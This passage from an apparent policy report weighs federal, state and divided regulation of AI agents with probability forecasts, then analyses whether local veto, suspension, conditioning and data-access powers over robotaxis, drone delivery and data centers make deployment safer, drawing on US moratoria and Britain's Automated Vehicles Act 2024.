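**Mainly federal (15 percent).** Under this forecast, federal law sets the main rules for agents already in use and overrides most state rules. The best argument for it is that a dangerous model can cause harm in every state at once, and only the federal government has the expertise and authority to stop it nationwide. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were considering such a power, along with an override of state AI laws. But the power would cover only the most advanced models,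 and a national authority over catastrophic risks could leave ordinary consumer complaints to the states. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the bill appeared far from a deal.

**Mainly state (40 percent).** Congress might pass no major AI law, leaving states to write and enforce most of the rules. The strongest argument for this outcome is Congress's record on privacy and self-driving cars. In the summer of 2026, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States can also work together. Kohler describes a group of more than 100 legislators from over two dozen states that helped produce the template for Colorado's 2024 law.

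Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that on the day the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of that law. This is also a reason for doubt, because federal officials may be able to weaken state laws even if Congress does nothing.

**Divided by development and deployment (45 percent).** A federal statute would govern how companies develop and test the most capable models, and states would keep most rules on use. This fits what states already do. Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a survey of state AI bills, found that most do not regulate how companies build AI systems.

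Some members of both parties also support a version of this division. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a bill with federal safety requirements for frontier models and emergency authority to stop dangerous ones. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could also add their own rules on development under this bill, so the division would be less clear-cut.

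This forecast is slightly more likely than the alternatives because the election improved the chances of a federal law and recent proposals leave states more authority. Such a law still faces serious obstacles. Hashim estimated the day after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto a bill that passed.

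| Forecast | Events in 2027 or 2028 that would count for it | Events that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly federal | Congress overrides state rules on using agents; a court accepts the FTC's theory that federal policy displaces state AI laws | Congress sets only a minimum standard; courts reject the FTC's theory |
| Mainly state | Federal bills keep stalling; a large state passes and enforces a law on agents | Courts block several state laws on AI use; Congress passes a frontier law |
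| Divided | The president signs a frontier law that leaves use to the states; courts uphold state rules on what agents may do | The president successfully vetoes such a law; courts treat ordinary product rules as rules on development |

The mainly state and divided outcomes would look much the same for the mother whose Dot bought the wrong laptop, because under either she would probably complain to her state's attorney general.

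A disaster could change these odds more than any of the events in the table. Congress created the FAA's predecessor in 1958 after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules. If AI agents caused a comparable disaster across many states, Congress might give a federal agency control over the use of agents as well as their development.

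## Whether a local power to refuse makes deployment safer

San Francisco and San Diego both wanted more control over robotaxis than California gave them, and both could cite real incidents. But cities could also use a power to refuse deployment against safe systems, so it makes deployment safer only if they use it mostly against dangerous ones.

### More vetoes, less change

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) compared governments by how easily they can change policy. He defined a veto player as a person or group that must agree before policy can change. A city with a veto over robotaxis would be a veto player. In his later book, *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that policy changes less as the number of veto players grows, or as their views move further apart.

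Vetoes make policy harder to change, which can be good or bad. They keep out robotaxis that have not yet arrived, whether or not the cars are safe, and can keep robotaxis on the road once they are there. In the fall of 2025, for example, no state or local body in Texas could suspend Waymo's service, so stopping it by law would have required both houses of the legislature and the governor to agree.

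*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual view that governments with more veto players keep their commitments better but adapt less easily. Governments overseeing autonomous AI systems need to adapt quickly, because a company that updates its software every few weeks can introduce a new fault at any time. This is a reason to require fewer approvals to pause a service than to start one.

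### When a refusal is worthwhile

Let *p* be the chance that a system would do more harm than good in a city. Let *H* be the harm that a refusal would prevent if the system is bad, and *B* the benefit that the city would lose if the system is good. Refusing is worthwhile when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

which is the same as saying that *p* is greater than *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

In a city with Austin's mileage, a year's delay would lead to about 55 injury crashes that Waymo's cars would have avoided, as estimated earlier. If a dangerous fleet would instead cause 220 extra crashes, the city should refuse only when it thinks the chance that the fleet is dangerous is above 55 ÷ 275, or 20 percent. Waymo's record suggests a much lower chance, at least in the weather and on the streets where its cars have driven. The chance might be above 20 percent for a company that has never published its mileage.

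One careful city could do well with this rule, but the result changes if many bodies must all agree before anyone can use the system. Suppose that each body refuses 5 percent of safe systems and 50 percent of harmful ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. With 20 bodies, the chance that all of them approve a safe system is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

| Bodies that must agree | Chance that a safe system gets through | Chance that a harmful system is stopped |
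|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 36% | Over 99.9% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few bodies. Going from three to 20 stops a few more harmful systems, but it also blocks somewhat more than half of the safe systems that three would have let through.

Real councils tend to make the same mistakes because they read the same news and hear from the same lobbyists. If all 20 always made the same mistakes, they would do exactly as well as one body, approving 95 percent of safe systems and catching half of the harmful ones. Real councils would probably do better than one body but worse than 20 independent ones. Shared mistakes also weaken the case for having many reviewers, since 20 councils that rely on a company's own test results would all miss a fault that the tests missed.

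### One city's refusal or everyone's

The 36 percent figure applies only if one refusal stops the system everywhere. If each city's refusal covers only its own streets, a safe system would still operate in 19 of the 20 cities on average. A harmful one would operate in about ten and hurt people there, but the other cities could learn by comparing those ten cities' records. This works only if some cities go first and someone collects comparable records.

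Robotaxis mostly fit this second arrangement. A company can use software to limit where its cars drive, and Waymo opened in Nashville while Boston stayed closed. The exceptions are trips that cross a city line and suspected software faults. After California's order, for example, Waymo chose to pause freeway rides in every state.

Drone delivery is partly local. A town can refuse a hub without affecting its neighbors' hubs, but if towns could also refuse flights overhead, one could block a route between two others that wanted the service. A delivery over four towns would then need four approvals, and with the same 5 percent error rate, a safe route would get all four about 81 percent of the time.

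Whether a local power to refuse makes AI agents safer depends on what the government refuses. A state can refuse one feature within its own borders, but refusing the underlying model would affect users everywhere. If every state could refuse a model, a safe model would need approval from 50 bodies instead of the 20 in the table. By the same calculation, it would get through about 8 percent of the time.

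### What cities know, and when they know it

Local officials have often noticed problems first, as San Francisco's firefighters and Austin's school district did.

In both places, however, the knowledge came from watching the cars on the road. The school-bus fault was Austin's best evidence, but a council voting on Waymo's entry in early 2025 could not have known about it, because a software release introduced the fault that August. Such early warning supports a power to act during deployment much more than a power to prevent it.

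Local officials have some relevant knowledge before deployment. A transit agency knows where a stalled car would block a trolley, and a fire chief knows which streets the engines use. A city could use this knowledge to refuse a particular pickup area without refusing the whole service.

Cities also refuse for reasons other than safety. Drivers in New York or Boston who would lose work can lobby the council in person, but the people whom safer cars would spare from a crash next year can't, because they don't know who they are. A council that adds lost fares to *H* will refuse at a lower chance of danger. Protecting livelihoods is a legitimate aim, but it does not make the streets safer, and a city could pursue it more directly with a fund for displaced drivers, as Washington's bill proposes.

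Local governments can also lack the expertise to judge an AI system. Even New York City's consumer department missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found in hiring-software audits, and a small town would have fewer people with that expertise.

### What the data center moratoria show about motives

In 2026, hundreds of local governments used their existing zoning powers to temporarily ban new data centers. Data centers are buildings rather than AI systems, and their noise and water use mostly affect the surrounding area, so this should be a favorable test for local control.

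Counts of local data center restrictions vary. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, report more than 300 local moratoria, including 173 passed in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. By early October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had adopted a pause or a ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites an August count of more than 530 local laws, which includes restrictions short of a ban.

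Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that most local data center moratoriums are pauses that give officials time to write standards. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) describes an incomplete list of 76 local attempts, only three of which had produced permanent bans.

The reasons that officials give are mainly about utilities and neighbors:

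| Place | Action | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| DeKalb County, Georgia | 100-day pause, July 2025 | Generator fumes, water, stormwater, noise, electric rates |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | 150-day pause, June 2026 | Electricity and water prices |
| Marshalltown, Iowa | Four-month pause, August 2026 | Electricity, water, noise, emergency response, traffic and others |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 135-day pause, October 2026 | Electricity, backup generators, water, noise, air quality and others |
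| Boise, Idaho | Moratorium on the largest centers, November 2026 | Electricity, water, land, noise, heat and emissions |

None of these reasons concerns what AI systems do once they are running. By contrast, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March would halt data center construction nationwide until Congress protects the public from the dangers of AI. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) is the source for the DeKalb entry, and *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) is the source for Marshalltown, Memphis and Boise.

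The official reasons for opposing data centers may be incomplete. In a 2026 poll by the energy news site Heatmap, more than seven in ten Americans opposed a new data center near their home, up from just over four in ten the previous fall. More than half held data centers largely responsible for rising electricity prices, and nearly half were pessimistic about how AI would affect their own lives. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) classified about 13 percent of opponents' Reddit posts as political opposition, including posts that questioned who would benefit and who would pay. Some towns also want to keep the decision local. The supervisor of Perth, New York, mentioned local control along with energy use, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud More Moratoriums on Data Centers*.

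One of the most common reasons for refusing data centers, that they raise electric bills, may be partly mistaken. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that data centers modestly lowered average retail electricity rates between 2015 and 2024, with a 10 percent increase in data center capacity reducing residential prices by about 0.4 percent. A plausible explanation is that utilities could spread the fixed cost of wires and power plants over more sales. But the estimate is an average and doesn't cover the much larger facilities of 2026, so it does not show that Charlotte was wrong to worry.

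The towns have a better argument about water. *Beyond PUE* (2026) takes its name from power usage effectiveness, the standard measure of how much of a data center's electricity goes to computing rather than to cooling and other overhead. A facility can score very well on this measure while drawing drinking water from an already strained aquifer, and another with the same score might do almost no local harm. A national regulator looking only at the score could not tell them apart, but a local water department could.

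Many of the moratoria are poorly drafted. Bommarito analyzed the texts of 348, some of which covered solar farms, wind turbines or battery storage instead of data centers. About 59 percent did not define what they were pausing, so a business with a room full of servers could be unsure whether the moratorium applied to it. Only about one in five contained the detailed findings that courts expect.

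Some moratoria also fail quickly in court or under the threat of a lawsuit. Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium after two weeks, when a developer sued for $100 million and argued that Texas counties have no zoning power, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

The law firm also notes that governments can use a pause as leverage while they develop standards and bargaining positions. Other governments act because a higher one has not. CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans that California cities and counties had passed or proposed since June, after state regulation failed to keep up. Boise had no applications for the largest kind of data center, but its mayor said she was acting "in the absence of a statewide moratorium".

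So far, these refusals have not stopped the national buildout. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found that moratoria would probably delay only three. Those three account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoria. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports a much larger estimate from another research group, Data Center Watch, that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That estimate covers local opposition in general, not just moratoria, so the two do not directly conflict.

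A state's refusal has more effect than a local one. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, consider a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk to the national datacenter buildout.

Local refusals can also move the harm elsewhere. The AI Now Institute, which supports moratoria, warns that a city or county pause may push construction into a neighboring area with weaker protections. Tilton (2026) reports in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that many new facilities are going to rural areas, where bans are less common.

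The moratoria suggest that local governments respond to real local problems, but also to public anger, distrust and the chance to bargain. A town's refusal is therefore weak evidence that a technology is dangerous. If councils could refuse AI agents, many would probably do so over jobs or a general dislike of AI, and they would have no equivalent of the water department to warn them of local risks.

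### Consent with a deadline

Britain has given councils a veto over robotaxis but limited how they can use it. Under section 85 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the national government may not permit a taxi-like service without the consent of every licensing authority in whose area the service may operate. Each authority has six weeks to answer. If it does not answer, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

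*Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance on the system in England, says that a council must answer a formal request with yes or no, so a council that wants fewer cars or different pickup points has to negotiate before the request arrives. The council may consider matters such as parking, empty cars circling and its own transport plans, but it does not have to judge whether the car can drive safely, because national agencies do that. The act provides no specific right of appeal against a refusal.

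The deadline prevents a council from blocking a service by doing nothing, and the division of work avoids relying on councils' limited expertise. But a council can still refuse a safe service to protect its taxi drivers, as long as it gives written reasons. The deadline also doesn't solve the problem of multiple vetoes, because a service that crosses a boundary needs consent from the councils on both sides, and either can end the application by refusing.

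If San Francisco had held this power in January 2023, when it asked California to reject Waymo's request to sell rides throughout the city, it could have refused by itself. A refusal would have prevented some blocked streets, but it would also have kept out a service whose safety advantage, on Waymo's own figures, is much larger in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The British rule would probably have made the city's streets less safe in this case.

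### Conditions on place and time

A power to set conditions would let a city restrict a service where or when it causes trouble. With that power, Austin's school district could have ordered Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours in November 2025, instead of only asking it to.

The condition would have prevented up to five illegal passes over the next eight weeks, none of which injured a child. If the cars did 40 percent of their driving in those hours, keeping them parked on 25 school days would also have removed about half a million miles of driving. Based on Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had one or two more injury crashes than the cars over that distance. A parent might reasonably accept that trade, because a child hit while crossing to a bus could easily die. But a rule that kept the cars off streets where a bus was loading would have given most of the protection while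 removing far fewer miles.

A state should limit such conditions, because a city could set hours so restrictive that they amount to a ban. The state could require evidence of a specific hazard, which the district in the example had, and end each condition once the company shows that it has fixed the fault.

### Emergency suspension

With the power to suspend service in an emergency, San Francisco's mayor could have ordered Waymo's cars off the streets during the December 2025 blackout instead of telephoning the company's chief executive. The order would not have moved cars that were already stuck, but it could have kept others from starting trips and getting stuck. California's new emergency zones may not suit a citywide blackout, because each zone surrounds a particular incident.

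A short suspension does little harm even when it is a mistake. At Austin's mileage, suspending Waymo for three days would lead to about half an additional injury crash, compared with 55 for a year-long suspension. If the suspension expired after three days unless the state renewed it, a city could act on early and incomplete evidence without keeping a safe service out for long. The city's power would need a limit on repeated use, or a hostile council could suspend the same company every week.

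In Britain, national officials rather than local councils can suspend or restrict a service. They don't need the council's consent, but they must notify it and consider its views before making a final decision. But the council must consent again when a company asks to add cars. Expanding a service therefore takes more agreement than stopping it, which suits a technology whose faults often appear only in use.

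### A right to incident data

Local governments could also get the right to see information that companies already have. Section 88 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the British government make a permit conditional on the permit holder collecting information and sharing it with public authorities.

Data on each company's stops and mileage would have helped San Francisco most before the state's vote in August 2023. The fire department's log could not show how often each company's cars caused trouble per mile. With the data, the city could have given the commission separate rates for Cruise and Waymo. If Cruise's rate was much worse, the commission could have approved Waymo and held back Cruise instead of approving both. Even so, the data might not have predicted the October crash.

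The data center disputes have the same problem. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* notes that estimates of the facilities' effects vary greatly because researchers cannot see the companies' figures. A town that knew how much water a proposed facility was expected to use would have less reason to impose a pause to find out.

Data alone would not have stopped Waymo's cars in Austin, where the school district already had video of the violations. But a power to request data cannot keep a safe product off the market, so a mistaken request does much less harm than a mistaken refusal. This power also suits AI agents best, because their mistakes are hard for outsiders to see. A state could require companies to report how often their agents make false statements to outsiders and how quickly they correct them. The reports would have to give only totals or leave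 out names, because an agent's full records include its user's private messages.
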